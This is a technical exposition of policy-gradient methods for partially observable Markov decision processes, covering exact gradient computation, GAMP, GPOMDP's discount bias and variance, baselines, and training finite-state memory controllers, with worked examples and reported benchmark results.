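Baxter and Bartlett saw no point in computing this gradient for a model small enough for policy iteration, and their argument holds when the agent can see the state. A round of policy iteration and a step of gradient ascent both require solving linear systems of the same size, but policy iteration needs far fewer rounds. Policy iteration solved the three-state MDP after evaluating two policies. If a single parameter θ sets the probability of the better action in all three states to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), gradient ascent with a step size of 1 needs about 180 steps to raise this probability from 50 to 99 percent. The probability never reaches 100 percent, because the gradient shrinks as the policy gets closer to deterministic.

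There are two minor exceptions. A designer may want a policy of a particular form, such as a short rule that an engineer can check, and policy iteration may not find one. The exact gradient is also useful for testing other methods. Baxter and colleagues computed it for the three-state MDP to measure the error of GPOMDP's estimates.

In their conference paper, Baxter and Bartlett say that computing the exact gradient for small POMDPs may be an "interesting avenue for further investigation". When the state is hidden, this can take much less computation than exact planning. The computation needed for the gradient depends on the size of the chain, while exact planning also depends on how many ways the agent could respond to its observations. The shuttle problem has only 8 states, yet an exact solver took 46 minutes to plan 9 steps ahead. A controller with 5 memory states produces a chain of 40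 state-memory pairs, and solving the corresponding linear system takes about 64,000 operations, a tiny fraction of a second.

The exact gradient matters less for small POMDPs than it did in 2001, because point-based solvers can now handle many of them. For a small model with discounted reward and a known starting belief, such a solver is probably the better method to try first. The exact gradient is more attractive when the aim is to maximize average reward, or when the agent has to run a small controller instead of tracking a belief.

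For tasks with a fixed number of steps, a newer method also competes with it. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* reports substantial speedups over policy-gradient methods on several POMDPs, both with and without a model. The paper proves that improving the policy one time step at a time takes the least computation when the algorithm sweeps forward through the steps and then back. Neighbouring steps share most of their calculations, so each improvement requires updating only one set of state probabilities or one set of values. Always sweeping in the same direction takes nearly twice as much computation per improvement on long tasks, because the algorithm must return to the start after each sweep. The method finds only deterministic policies, so it does not replace the gradient when the policy must use the same table at every step and needs randomness.

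### Replacing the inverse with a series

Solving the linear systems takes a lot of computation when the chain has many thousands of states. *Scalable Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (Aberdeen and Baxter, 2002) introduced GAMP (Gradient Approximation of Modelled POMDPs), an algorithm that avoids this. Aberdeen and Baxter posted the conference paper online in December 2025 as *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs*.

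GAMP replaces the column h with a sum of expected future rewards,

x_N = r + Pr + P²r + … + P^N r.

Entry i of P^n r is the expected reward n steps after the chain starts in state i. If η is positive, x_N grows without limit as N grows, because each further step adds about η to every entry. But ∇P maps any vector with equal entries to zero, so ∇P x_N still converges.

GAMP does not invert any matrices. It starts with r, repeatedly multiplies by P and adds each result to a running sum. If each state has only c possible successors, each multiplication takes about c × n operations instead of n². GAMP finds the stationary distribution in a similar way, by starting with any distribution and multiplying it by P until it stops changing.

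In the switching example, 20 terms of the series give a gradient of 0.58 and 50 terms give 0.695, against the true value of 0.7. Three terms give −0.03, which has the wrong sign, because they include the full cost of action a but only a small part of its delayed benefit. (Estimates from experience can fail in the same way if β is too small.)

Aberdeen and Baxter prove that the error in each slope is at most

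B R |A| τ e^(−⌊N/τ⌋) / (1 − e^(−1)).

Here R is the largest reward magnitude, |A| is the number of actions, and B limits how quickly the controller's probabilities can change relative to their size. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With mixing time τ, the distribution after N steps from any starting state differs from the stationary one by at most e^(−⌊N/τ⌋). Adding τ more terms therefore divides the bound by e, about 2.7. With τ = 50 and N = 500, the bound is 0.0036 times B R |A|.

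Since τ is hard to calculate for a large problem, in practice GAMP stops when further terms barely change the result. This test can stop it too early when the chain mixes slowly. If 99.9 percent of the error remains after each step, the change per step falls to 0.0001 while the error is still 0.1.

Aberdeen and Baxter timed the method on a robot navigation problem with 209 hidden states and a controller with 5 memory states, which makes 1,045 pairs. Only 2.4 percent of the entries in P were not zero. On a 433 MHz Pentium II, the calculation took:

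| Step | Exact, seconds | GAMP, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary distribution π | 315 | 3.5 |
| Inverse, or 500 steps of the series | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| Derivatives ∇P | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 361.5 | 40.9 |

GAMP took 11.3 percent of the time, and its gradient pointed 0.42 degrees away from the true one, so a short step in GAMP's direction gains more than 99.99 percent of what a step of the same length along the true gradient would gain.

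However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the series. Almost all the savings come from the stationary distribution, which the exact calculation found by an unnecessarily slow method. Solving π′(I − P + ee′) = e′, where ee′ is a matrix of ones, also gives π exactly and should take no longer than the 10.5-second inverse. The exact gradient would then take less than a minute, compared with 41 seconds for GAMP. GAMP's advantage grows with the number of states, because the time to compute an inverse grows with the cube of that number.

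### Two robots in a factory

The largest test of GAMP in the paper has 21,632 states. Two robots share a factory floor with 13 locations. One must carry unfinished parts from the left side to the middle, where a machine processes them instantly. The other must carry the processed parts to the right side, and each delivery earns a reward of 1. A robot can be in any of the 13 locations, face any of 4 directions, and either carry a part or not, which makes 104 combinations. The two robots together have 104² combinations, and this number doubles because a part may or may not be waiting in the middle.

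Each robot can move forward, turn left, turn right or wait. It can detect only which of the four directions have walls and whether it is in the top corridor. Actions and sensors each fail 10 percent of the time. When its sensors fail, a robot detects no walls.

The policy is a table with a row for each of the 1,024 joint observations and a column for each of the 16 joint actions, so it has 16,384 parameters. An earlier gradient method by Meuleau and colleagues needed a separate iterative solution for each parameter, but GAMP needs only two, however many parameters there are.

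GAMP's policy delivered 0.0651 parts per step, or about one every 15 steps, the same as a policy that Aberdeen and Baxter designed by hand. The robots learned to circle the factory in opposite directions, which makes collisions less likely, and to wait when their sensors failed. On a 1.3 GHz desktop computer, GAMP took about 17 minutes to reach a reward of 0.05 per step and used less than 47 megabytes of memory. All ten runs gave the same result because GAMP uses no random samples and every run began with all parameters at zero, so their agreement is little evidence of reliability.

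The factory problem does not require memory, but GAMP also succeeded on a task where an agent must read a signpost and remember it, as long as each memory state could lead to only a few others.

### What faster computers change

In 2002 a desktop computer could not solve the factory problem directly. The problem's transition matrix has 468 million entries and takes up about 3.7 gigabytes when stored in full. An ordinary laptop can hold that today, and a machine that does a trillion operations per second can solve a linear system of this size in about ten seconds. For chains with a few thousand states, the exact calculation is now so fast that there is little reason to approximate it.

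This advantage soon disappears as problems grow. Giving the factory controller 5 memory states would produce 108,160 pairs, and the full matrix would take up 94 gigabytes. Each additional robot multiplies the number of states by 104, so a third robot would bring it to about 2.2 million, and the matrix would take up 40 terabytes. Storing only the non-zero entries saves a great deal of space, since with two robots each state has at most 16 possible successors, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

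Faster hardware does not supply a missing model either. The formula gives the exact gradient only for the model the designer puts in. In the switching example, suppose the designer assumes that action a succeeds with probability 0.1, but the true probability is 0.02. At p = 0.1, the true gradient is about −0.06, while the designer's calculation still gives 0.7. Estimating a model can still be worthwhile. Aberdeen and Baxter point out that it may take fewer trials than learning a policy directly, which matters when trials are slow, expensive or dangerous.

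### Gradients in software verification

Researchers in software verification also use gradients to set the parameters of a Markov chain, and therefore of a randomised controller. Heck, Spel and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability*, consider tasks that end when the chain reaches a target. The expected total reward from state i is then

x(i) = r(i) + Σ_j p_ij(θ) x(j),

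with x = 0 at the target. Differentiating with respect to one parameter gives a second linear system for the slopes:

∂x(i) = Σ_j [∂p_ij(θ) x(j) + p_ij(θ) ∂x(j)].

Every run eventually reaches the target, so removing the target's row and column from I − P makes it invertible without a correction like eπ′.

Heck and colleagues solve these equations numerically at the current parameter values. A general formula for x in terms of the parameters would be impractical, since its length can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. They search for parameters that meet a given reward target, and restart from a random point if the search gets stuck below it.

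They compared several kinds of gradient step. The most successful uses only the sign of each slope. One reason is that in many of the test problems, the best value of a parameter is often at the edge of its permitted range, so it is enough to know which way to move the parameter. In a maze with 5,340 states, this was true of 1,257 of the 2,624 parameters. The method was faster than particle swarm optimisation, which tries many parameter settings at once, on every problem that both could handle. It was often at least ten times faster than a method based on convex optimisation, although that method did better on a rock-sampling problem.

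The computation for a maze with 61,000 states and 29,749 parameters exceeded the two-hour limit. This may be partly because Heck and colleagues compute the gradient by solving one linear system for x and another for each parameter. To save time, they update only 32 parameters at once, but a single pass through all the parameters still requires solving more than 30,000 linear systems. The full gradient requires only two, one for x and one for the expected number of visits to each state, which plays the same role here as π does for average reward.

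### One controller for many possible models

An exact gradient can also help when the designer has a list of possible models but does not know which is correct. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, look for a finite-state controller whose worst result across all the models is as good as possible. Their algorithm finds the model on which the current controller does worst, takes ten gradient steps on that model, and repeats.

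A version of the corridor problem shows why this is harder than following a single gradient. Suppose the dock always leads to the north corridor in one model and always to the south corridor in the other. If the robot turns left with probability θ, its average reward is θ/(1 + θ) in the first model and (1 − θ)/(2 − θ) in the second. The worst-case reward is highest at θ = 0.5, where both rewards are 1/3. The slopes there are +0.44 and −0.44, so a step along either one raises the reward in one model and lowers it in the other. With a step size of 0.1, the worst-case reward falls from 0.333 to 0.313. Galesloot and colleagues therefore shrink the steps over time and keep the best controller found so far.

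The algorithm merges the transitions that several models share and uses a verification tool to find the worst model in this combined description, because checking each model separately would take too long when there are many. The largest test had about 131,000 models, each with 737 states.

The researchers compared the new algorithm with four alternatives, which either optimised for one model at a time or treated the unknown model as part of the hidden state, with every model equally likely. The full sets were too large for these alternatives, so each received a random sample of ten models. On the largest problem, the best alternative achieved 64 percent of the new algorithm's worst-case value over the full set. Some of this gap came from the ten-model limit, since the new algorithm reached 91 percent under the same limit. On two of the three problems with fewer models, at least one alternative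 did slightly better than the new algorithm. Searching for the worst case therefore seems most useful when a small sample is likely to miss the difficult models.

More recent work uses the model to evaluate a policy rather than to compute its gradient. Hudák, Kurečka and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent neural network on simulated experience and then extract a finite-state controller that imitates it. Unlike the network, the controller can be evaluated exactly with linear algebra. On problems with large state spaces, this approach outperformed the best existing solvers, both for single POMDPs and for sets of possible models.

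## Estimating the gradient from experience

Without a model, or with too many states for linear algebra, a designer has to estimate the gradient from runs of the system. One way is to run the policy, change one parameter slightly, run it again and compare the average rewards. This takes a separate run for every parameter, or 16,384 runs for the two factory robots, and each estimate depends on a small difference between two noisy averages. Score-function methods avoid the separate runs by estimating every slope from the same run.

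### The score-function identity

Suppose that a random outcome x has probability q(θ, x) and gives a reward r(x). The expected reward is Σ_x r(x) q(θ, x), and its gradient is Σ_x r(x) ∇q(θ, x). This sum is not an average over outcomes, so sampling cannot estimate it directly. Multiplying and dividing each term by q turns it into one:

∇E[r(X)] = Σ_x q(θ, x) r(x) ∇q(θ, x)/q(θ, x) = E[r(X) ∇q(θ, X)/q(θ, X)].

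The ratio ∇q/q is called the score. It is positive for outcomes that become more likely as the parameter rises. Multiplying the reward of each sampled outcome by that outcome's score and averaging the products gives an estimate of the gradient. Statisticians and engineers have used this identity since the 1960s, according to Baxter and Bartlett.

For example, suppose an agent chooses action a with probability p and action b otherwise. Action a earns a reward of 1 and b earns 0. The score with respect to p is 1/p after a and −1/(1 − p) after b, so reward times score is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, which is the correct slope because the expected reward is p.

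The outcome can also be a whole run of states, observations and actions. Its probability is a product:

q = Pr(X_0) × Π_t ν_{Y_t}(X_t) μ_{U_t}(θ, Y_t) p_{X_t X_{t+1}}(U_t),

where Y_t and U_t are the observation and action at step t. By the product rule, the score of a product is the sum of the scores of its factors. The parameters appear only in the policy μ, so the other factors have a score of zero, which leaves

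∇q/q = Σ_t ∇μ_{U_t}(θ, Y_t)/μ_{U_t}(θ, Y_t).

The transition and observation probabilities no longer appear in the expression. They still determine how often each run occurs, but running the system produces runs at those frequencies. The designer only has to know the policy, the one part of the problem they wrote.

### REINFORCE and the need for a landmark

Williams's REINFORCE applies this identity to tasks that come in episodes. It adds up the scores from each episode, multiplies the sum by that episode's total reward, and averages the results over many episodes. The average converges to the exact gradient of expected reward per episode.

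The usual version of the estimate multiplies each action's score only by the rewards that follow it, which reduces noise. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, and its score averages zero whatever happened before it, so multiplying its score by an earlier reward adds only noise.

An endless run has no episodes, but the designer can create them by cutting the run each time the system returns to some fixed state. What happens after a return does not depend on what happened before it, so the pieces are independent. If a piece lasts T steps, earns a total reward R and has a total score z, then average reward is η = E[R]/E[T], and the quotient rule gives

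∇η = E[(R − ηT) z]/E[T].

The corridor robot can use the dock for this because its camera recognises the dock. Each piece contains exactly one visit to the dock, so R is always 1 and the robot learns only from how long each trip takes.

Many problems have no recurrent state that is both visited often and easy to recognise. The average time between visits to state i is 1/π(i). If the two factory robots spent equal time in all 21,632 of their joint states, they would return to each about once every 21,632 steps. They also could not recognise the state from their sensors, since many joint states produce the same observations. A state that is common under the first policy may also become rare as the policy improves. Baxter and Bartlett consider it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to get an unbiased estimate from simulation alone without access to a recurrent state.

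Without a landmark, the sum of past scores would keep getting noisier, so the estimator has to reduce or drop the influence of old actions. It can keep only the last n scores, which requires storing n numbers per parameter, or shrink the old sum by a factor β at each step, which requires storing only one. Both methods introduce bias because they ignore or underweight the delayed effects of an action.

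### GPOMDP, line by line

GPOMDP uses the second option. It keeps two lists with one number per parameter: the trace z, which is a fading sum of past scores, and the running average Δ, which is the gradient estimate. Both start at zero. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the algorithm does the following:

1. Observe Y_t and draw an action U_t from the policy μ(θ, Y_t).
2. Let the system move to its next state, and receive the reward r(X_{t+1}).
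3. Update the trace: z ← βz + ∇μ_{U_t}(θ, Y_t)/μ_{U_t}(θ, Y_t).
4. Update the average: Δ ← Δ + [r(X_{t+1}) z − Δ]/(t + 1).

The parameters θ stay fixed throughout the run. The fourth line computes the average of reward times trace without storing the earlier products. An action's score has weight 1 for the first reward after the action, β for the next, β² for the one after that, and so on.

Suppose the corridor robot turns left with probability 0.8, and β is also 0.8. The score is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a left turn and −1/0.2 = −5 for a right turn. At the dock the robot has no choice to make, so the score is zero. A short run might go like this:

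| Position | Turn | Score | Reward after the move | Trace z | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South corridor | Left | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| South corridor | Right | −5 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| Dock | None | 0 | 0 | −3.2 | −1.33 |
| North corridor | Left | 1.25 | 1 | −1.31 | −1.33 |

Four steps are far too few for a reliable estimate. Over a very long run, the estimate would converge to −0.58, which differs from the exact gradient of −0.69 because of the bias from β.

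Baxter and Bartlett prove that Δ converges with probability 1 to a fixed vector ∇_β η, described below, if the chain has a single stationary distribution and both rewards and scores are bounded. Whether the scores are bounded depends on how the designer parameterizes the policy. If θ is the probability of an action, the action's score grows without limit as θ approaches zero, but if the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the score always lies between −1 and 1.

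When an action directly lowers the immediate reward, the action's score has to be included before the multiplication in the fourth line. The switching example needs this correction.

### What GPOMDP leaves out

Let J_β(i) be the discounted reward from state i onwards, with β as the discount. As with any discounted value, J_β = r + βPJ_β. Substituting r = J_β − βPJ_β into ∇η = ∇π′r gives

∇η = ∇π′J_β − β∇π′PJ_β.

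Differentiating the stationary distribution's equation showed earlier that ∇π′P = ∇π′ − π′∇P. Therefore

∇η = (1 − β)∇π′J_β + βπ′∇P J_β.

GPOMDP drops the first term, which contains the change in the stationary distribution. The algorithm's average converges to

∇_β η = π′∇P J_β,

which is the second term without its factor β. That factor changes the length of the vector but not its direction.

The dropped term is hard to estimate from a run, because ∇π depends on how a change in policy slowly shifts the time spent in every state. The term shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, even though J_β grows without limit as its factor 1 − β goes to zero. The growing part of J_β is η/(1 − β), which is the same for every state, so it cancels because the entries of ∇π sum to zero. The rest of J_β stays bounded, so multiplying it by 1 − β sends it to zero.

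How close β must be to 1 depends on how long the effects of an action last. In the switching example, the advantage of starting in state 2 shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step. Such decay factors are eigenvalues of P. The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to the stationary distribution. The next largest in absolute value, λ₂, determines the slowest rate of decay.

An advantage that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor λ adds up to 1/(1 − λ) in total, but GPOMDP counts only 1/(1 − βλ). It therefore misses a share

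λ(1 − β)/(1 − βλ)

of the effect. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.9, the missing share is 47 percent. To miss only 10 percent, 1 − β has to be (1 − λ)/(9λ), which means β = 0.988 when λ is 0.9, and β = 0.9989 when λ is 0.99.

The bias theorem in Baxter and Bartlett has the same form. For a chain whose eigenvalues are all different,

1 − (∇η · β∇_β η)/‖∇η‖² ≤ K(1 − β)/(1 − β|λ₂|),

where K depends on the chain, the policy and the rewards but not on β. When the right-hand side is below 1, the approximate gradient is within 90 degrees of the true one, as gradient ascent requires. Their conference paper gives a version in terms of mixing time, which does not need distinct eigenvalues:

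‖∇η − ∇_β η‖ ≤ Cτ(1 − β).

Here τ is the mixing time and C depends on the number of states and the limits on rewards and scores. GPOMDP looks about 1/(1 − β) steps ahead, so 1/(1 − β) should be large compared with τ. The switching chain has a mixing time of 17 steps, while GPOMDP looks only about 10 steps ahead with β = 0.9 and about 100 with β = 0.99.

### How fast the noise grows

A β closer to 1 leaves more old scores in the trace, which makes the estimate noisier. Baxter and Bartlett say in a footnote that the variance grows roughly as 1/(1 − β), but later they give 1/(1 − β)² and cite a proof in another of their papers.

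The result behind the second rate is a theorem from 2000 about the length of the run. As Baxter and Bartlett loosely state it, every slope in Δ is within ε of its limit with high probability once the run is longer than a constant times

τ/(ε²(1 − β)²).

Solving for ε² gives a squared error of about τ/((1 − β)²T) after T steps. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) prove a related bound in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the chain is finite, can get from any state to any other, and has no fixed cycles. They also assume that rewards and scores are bounded, and that the run starts from the stationary distribution and continues past the last counted action to include its later rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the variance is then at most proportional to τ/T times the spread of the products of score and discounted reward. With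 rewards of size R, discounted reward can reach R/(1 − β), and squaring this gives the factor of 1/(1 − β)² in the squared error.

Both rates occur in practice, depending on the rewards. At one extreme, every reward equals the same constant c, so the estimate is c times the average trace, and its variance grows as 1/(1 − β)². At the other extreme, the rewards are independent noise with mean zero, and the variance grows only as 1/(1 − β²), about half of 1/(1 − β). The faster growth therefore comes from the average reward, which does not indicate which actions were good.

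Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward removes this part. It adds no bias, because the scores for any observation average to zero: Σ_u μ_u × ∇μ_u/μ_u = ∇1 = 0. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that as β approaches 1, the best baseline is the long-run average reward.

The effect is large in the switching example. The table gives the number of steps after which the standard error is half the size of the average estimate, so that the sign is fairly reliable, when the agent chooses each action half the time:

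| β | Average estimate (true gradient 0.7) | Steps with raw rewards | Steps with the average reward subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 9,000 | 4,400 |
| 0.99 | 0.62 | 61,000 | 8,900 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 4.2 million | 77,000 |

An increase from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the variance by 86 with raw rewards and by 11 after the subtraction, close to the factors of 100 and 10 expected from the two rates.

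For smaller β the average reward can be a poor baseline, as Greensmith and colleagues show. The earlier agent, which earns 1 for action a and nothing for b, gives an example. If it chooses a with probability 0.9 and β is 0, one sample of the gradient has a variance of 0.11 without a baseline. Subtracting the average reward, 0.9, raises the variance to 7.1, because the rare action b has a large score and its adjusted reward is now −0.9 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.1 lowers the variance to zero. The best constant baseline gives more weight to the rewards of unlikely actions, because their scores are larger. A baseline can also vary with the observation, and an agent can learn it as a critic.

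### Choosing β and the length of the run

In the switching example, one action costs 0.3 at once and brings a benefit that arrives slowly. Putting its numbers into the formula for ∇_β η, and adding the direct effect of the cost, gives

0.1/(1 − 0.9β) − 0.3.

The first part is the delayed benefit, which the estimator only partly includes, and the second is the full cost. The result is −0.20 at β = 0, zero at β of about 0.74, 0.23 at β = 0.9 and 0.62 at β = 0.99, approaching the true value of 0.7.

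When β is below 0.74, the approximate gradient points the wrong way for every policy. Gradient ascent would make the costly action rarer until the agent never used it. Starting from an even choice between the two actions, average reward would fall from 0.35 to 0, although 0.7 is achievable. A longer run would only make the designer more certain of the wrong answer. Any β above 0.74 leads to the best policy, because with a single parameter only the sign of the gradient matters. Finding that sign with a β of 0.9 takes a seventh of the steps that 0.99 needs with raw rewards.

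A good β is therefore the smallest one that still gives roughly the right direction. Baxter and colleagues describe a way to find it from one long run. The designer keeps a separate trace for each of several values of β, which takes little extra computation because they all use the same actions and rewards. The largest β whose estimate has settled by the end of the run serves as a reference, and the designer picks the smallest β whose direction is within 10 to 15 degrees of it. The point in the run where that estimate settled gives the run length for later estimates. Repeating the procedure is worthwhile when the parameters have changed a lot, because the mixing time may have changed too.

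The procedure fails if the reference value is too small. In the switching example, a designer who tried only values of β up to 0.7 would get gradient estimates that agree with each other but all have the wrong sign. The candidates should include values close to 1, and the run should be many times longer than 1/(1 − β) for the largest β tried.

If β is too large for the length of the run, separate runs with the same parameters give very different directions. Runs agree with each other when β is too small, but the estimated direction changes as β increases. The clearest sign that β is too small is that the measured average reward falls after a small step along a stable estimate. Knowledge of the problem also helps in choosing β. For example, if an action affects the reward only after 50 steps, a β of 0.9 gives that reward less than 1 percent of its proper weight.

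Many convergence proofs for average reward assumed that the designer knew the mixing time, which is usually not known in advance. *Global Optimality without Mixing Time Oracles* (2024) removes this assumption for MDPs with visible states. Its algorithm, MAC, has a guarantee that worsens only with the square root of the mixing time. In a grid navigation test, MAC earned more reward than an earlier policy-gradient method, especially when training data were scarce.

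### Tests on four problems

Baxter and colleagues first tried GPOMDP on the three-state MDP solved by hand with policy iteration, where they could compare its estimates with the exact gradient. The policy turned the two features of each state into action probabilities. Even at β = 0, where each action gets credit only for the next reward, the final estimate differed from the true gradient by 7.7 percent, and its direction was indistinguishable from the true gradient's.

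The transition table shows why β = 0 misses so little of the gradient. States A and B are equally valuable under the tested policy, so only the chance of being in C matters. The policy moves to C with probability 0.349 from C and 0.272 from A or B, so being in C now raises the chance of being there at the next step by only 0.077. This is the share of the gradient that β = 0 misses. The chain also has an eigenvalue of about −0.73, from alternating between A and B, but this alternation does not affect the reward, so a bound based on the largest eigenvalue magnitude below 1 is too pessimistic here.

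They then trained the policy in two ways. The online method changes the parameters at every step by the product of the step size, the reward and the trace. The conjugate-gradient method holds the parameters fixed while GPOMDP estimates the gradient, combines that gradient with the previous search direction, and searches for a peak along the resulting line. The conjugate-gradient method reliably came close to the optimal reward of 0.8 after about 100 steps of the MDP in total, while the online method needed about 1,000 with its best step size. With step sizes much above 10, the online method did not reliably reach the optimum.

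Part of the advantage came from how the line search handles noise. It looks for one point where the reward is still rising along the line and another where it is falling, so the peak must lie between them. Comparing measured rewards would be harder, because the rewards at nearby points are almost equal and distinguishing them would require very long runs. Using the same sequence of random numbers for every gradient estimate also helped considerably.

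The small number of steps says little about harder problems, since in this MDP the same action is best everywhere and shows its benefit at once. The other tests needed much more experience:

| Problem | β | Steps of experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state MDP | 0 | About 100 | Near-optimal |
| Puck on a flat square | 0.95 | 1 million per gradient estimate | Near-optimal in 96 of 100 runs |
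| Puck in a valley | 0.98 | About 40 million | Near-optimal in all 100 runs |
| Call admission | 0 | Under 2,000 | 98% of the best in its class |
| Call admission | 0.9 | About 500,000 | 99% of the best in its class |

The puck's controller was a neural network with eight hidden units, and it chose a new push ten times a second. Setting β = 0.95 gave a horizon of about two seconds. At first, the weights often grew quickly towards a poor policy, where the gradient almost vanished and training stalled. A penalty on large weights fixed most of these cases but slowed training. Four runs still failed, three of them because the line search overshot. The online method was slower on this problem and did not reliably find a good policy.

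The puck is too weak to drive straight out of the valley and must build up speed by going back and forth. A random controller takes about 10,000 steps to get out once, so 40 million steps equal about 4,000 such escapes. This success relied on some human help. Baxter and colleagues could not easily train one network for the whole task, so they used one for climbing out and another for staying on the high ground.

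The call admission problem shows the effect of β most clearly. A telephone company has a link with room for ten calls and earns 1, 2 or 4 for each call, depending on its type. Accepting a low-paying call brings in money immediately but may block a more valuable call later. In the switching example, the loss came before the gain. With β = 0 the estimator counts the payment but not the blocked calls, so training led to accepting every call, for an average reward of 0.784. The best policy of the kind being trained earns about 0.8. At the starting parameters, the estimated slope for the lowest-paying calls had the wrong sign until β reached about 0.93. A β of 0.9 closed about half of the 2 percent gap, and 0.95 closed most of it if the runs were long enough. A designer could reasonably stop at β = 0, since closing the second half of the gap took hundreds of times more experience than all the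 earlier improvement.

### The same bias in modern algorithms

Recent policy-gradient programs are usually designed to maximise discounted reward from a starting state. The exact gradient of that quantity weights a decision at step t by γ^t, so later decisions count less. Most programs leave this factor out. They use discounted values to evaluate actions but sample all visited states equally. In a task without an end, where rewards depend only on the state, the resulting update points on average in the same direction as GPOMDP's with β = γ. It is a biased estimate of both the gradient of discounted reward from the start and the gradient of average reward.

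Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the omission does not prevent the policy from approaching the optimum in a finite MDP when the agent sees the state and has separate parameters for every state. In that setting, wrong weights change how quickly the policy improves in each state, but a better action still becomes more likely. The omission can also speed up the final stage of learning. For more general policies, they prove that the error in the update direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1.

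The first guarantee fails when states are hidden. In an example from *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent passes through two states that look the same. To collect a reward, it must take one action in the first state and the other action in the second. If it takes the first of these actions with probability p in both states, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), so p = 1/2 is best. Leaving out the discount gives the second state too much weight, and training settles at p = γ/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.5 this is 1/3, which loses 11 percent of the achievable reward. With γ = 0.9 the loss is only 0.3 percent.

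Putting the missing factor back is easy but often unhelpful. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would get less than 1 percent of the weight of a decision at the start, so most of a long run would contribute almost nothing to learning. Wang and colleagues report that in earlier experiments PPO, one of the most widely used policy-gradient algorithms, sometimes did better without the factor. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) suggest that training on the later steps works as an extra task that helps the agent learn. They also examine programs meant to maximize undiscounted reward that still discount their value estimates. Like β, the discount in these programs trades bias against variance, and it also affects how well a neural network can represent the values.

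## Training policies with memory, and using a critic

GPOMDP needs only a small change to train a finite-state controller. Choosing the next memory state is a second action, so it has a score like any other action. Aberdeen and Baxter use this to build the IState-GPOMDP algorithm in *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs*.

Let ω_n(φ, y, m) be the probability that the controller moves from memory state m to memory state n after observation y, where φ are the memory's own parameters. The action then depends on the new memory state, with probabilities μ_u(θ, y, n). The algorithm keeps a separate trace for each set of parameters. At each step it does the following:

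1. Observe y and draw the new memory state n from ω(φ, y, m).
2. Draw an action u from μ(θ, y, n) and receive the next reward r.
3. Update both traces: z_φ ← βz_φ + ∇ω_n/ω_n and z_θ ← βz_θ + ∇μ_u/μ_u.
4. Update the running averages of r z_φ and r z_θ, which are the gradient estimates.

With a single memory state, this algorithm is ordinary GPOMDP. In general, it converges to the same approximate gradient as before, π′∇P J_β, except that the terms now describe a larger chain, in which each state pairs a hidden state with a memory state. The algorithm still needs no model, and the work per step does not grow with the number of hidden states.

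### Averaging over the memory

Drawing the memory state at random adds noise to the estimate. Some of this noise is unnecessary, because the designer wrote the probabilities ω and can average over them. Exp-GPOMDP, from the same paper, replaces the random memory state with a list α that holds the probability of each memory state:

α_new(n) = Σ_m α(m) ω_n(φ, y, m).

Exp-GPOMDP then draws the action from the averaged policy Σ_n α_new(n) μ_u(θ, y, n), so only the action is still random. On a robot navigation problem, it needed half as many steps per gradient estimate as IState-GPOMDP.

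Exp-GPOMDP takes more computation per step, though. With 20 memory states and 4 actions, the computation is roughly proportional to 20 + 4 = 24 for IState-GPOMDP and to 20 × 24 = 480 for Exp-GPOMDP.

Averaging also changes the policy, because the formula for α ignores which actions the agent took. For example, in the problem with two look-alike states, a controller might switch between two memory states with probability 0.9, choosing action A in one and B in the other. If it draws its memory state at random, it usually alternates correctly and earns 0.8 per step. If it tracks only the probabilities, they drift towards one half each, and the agent ends up choosing A or B with equal probability and earning 0. The two versions agree when the memory moves are deterministic.

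### When memory gets no training signal

Aberdeen and Baxter noticed that controllers with small random starting parameters failed to learn to use their memory on non-trivial problems. Their theorem explains why. Suppose the next memory state depends only on the observation, not on the current memory state, and the action probabilities are the same in every memory state. Then the slope of η is zero for every memory parameter. Changing the memory state has no effect on the actions, so the gradient does not indicate which memory changes would be useful.

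The look-alike states show what happens near such a point. Suppose the controller switches its memory state with probability s at each step. It then chooses A with probability 1/2 + a in one memory state and 1/2 − a in the other, so each memory state favours one action. After a step, the current memory state favours the correct next action only if the agent has just taken the action it did not favour, which happens with probability 1/2 − a. Switching with probability s turns this into 1/2 + a(2s − 1), and the average reward works out to

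η = 4a²(2s − 1).

The best choice is s = 1 and a = 1/2, which makes the agent alternate and earn 1. The partial derivatives are 8a² with respect to s and 8a(2s − 1) with respect to a. Both are zero at a = 0, where the agent earns nothing.

A small random start may not be enough to escape. At a = 0.05 the slope for s is only 0.02, compared with 2 at a = 1/2. If s starts at 0.4, the slope for a is negative, so gradient ascent with small steps shrinks a towards zero while s rises only to about 0.41. The agent learns to ignore its memory and toss a fair coin. It would escape from s = 0.4 only if a started above about 0.14.

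A controller whose parameters all start at zero never learns to use its memory. Its memory state is drawn at random at each step and carries no information about the past. All memory states therefore receive identical updates to their action probabilities and remain alike.

The paper's remedy is to use many memory states but let each one lead to only a few others, chosen at random before training. Different histories of observations then usually lead to different memory states, so the action probabilities in those states can begin to differ. The computation per step of IState-GPOMDP grows with the number of permitted moves rather than the number of memory states, so a large controller is practical.

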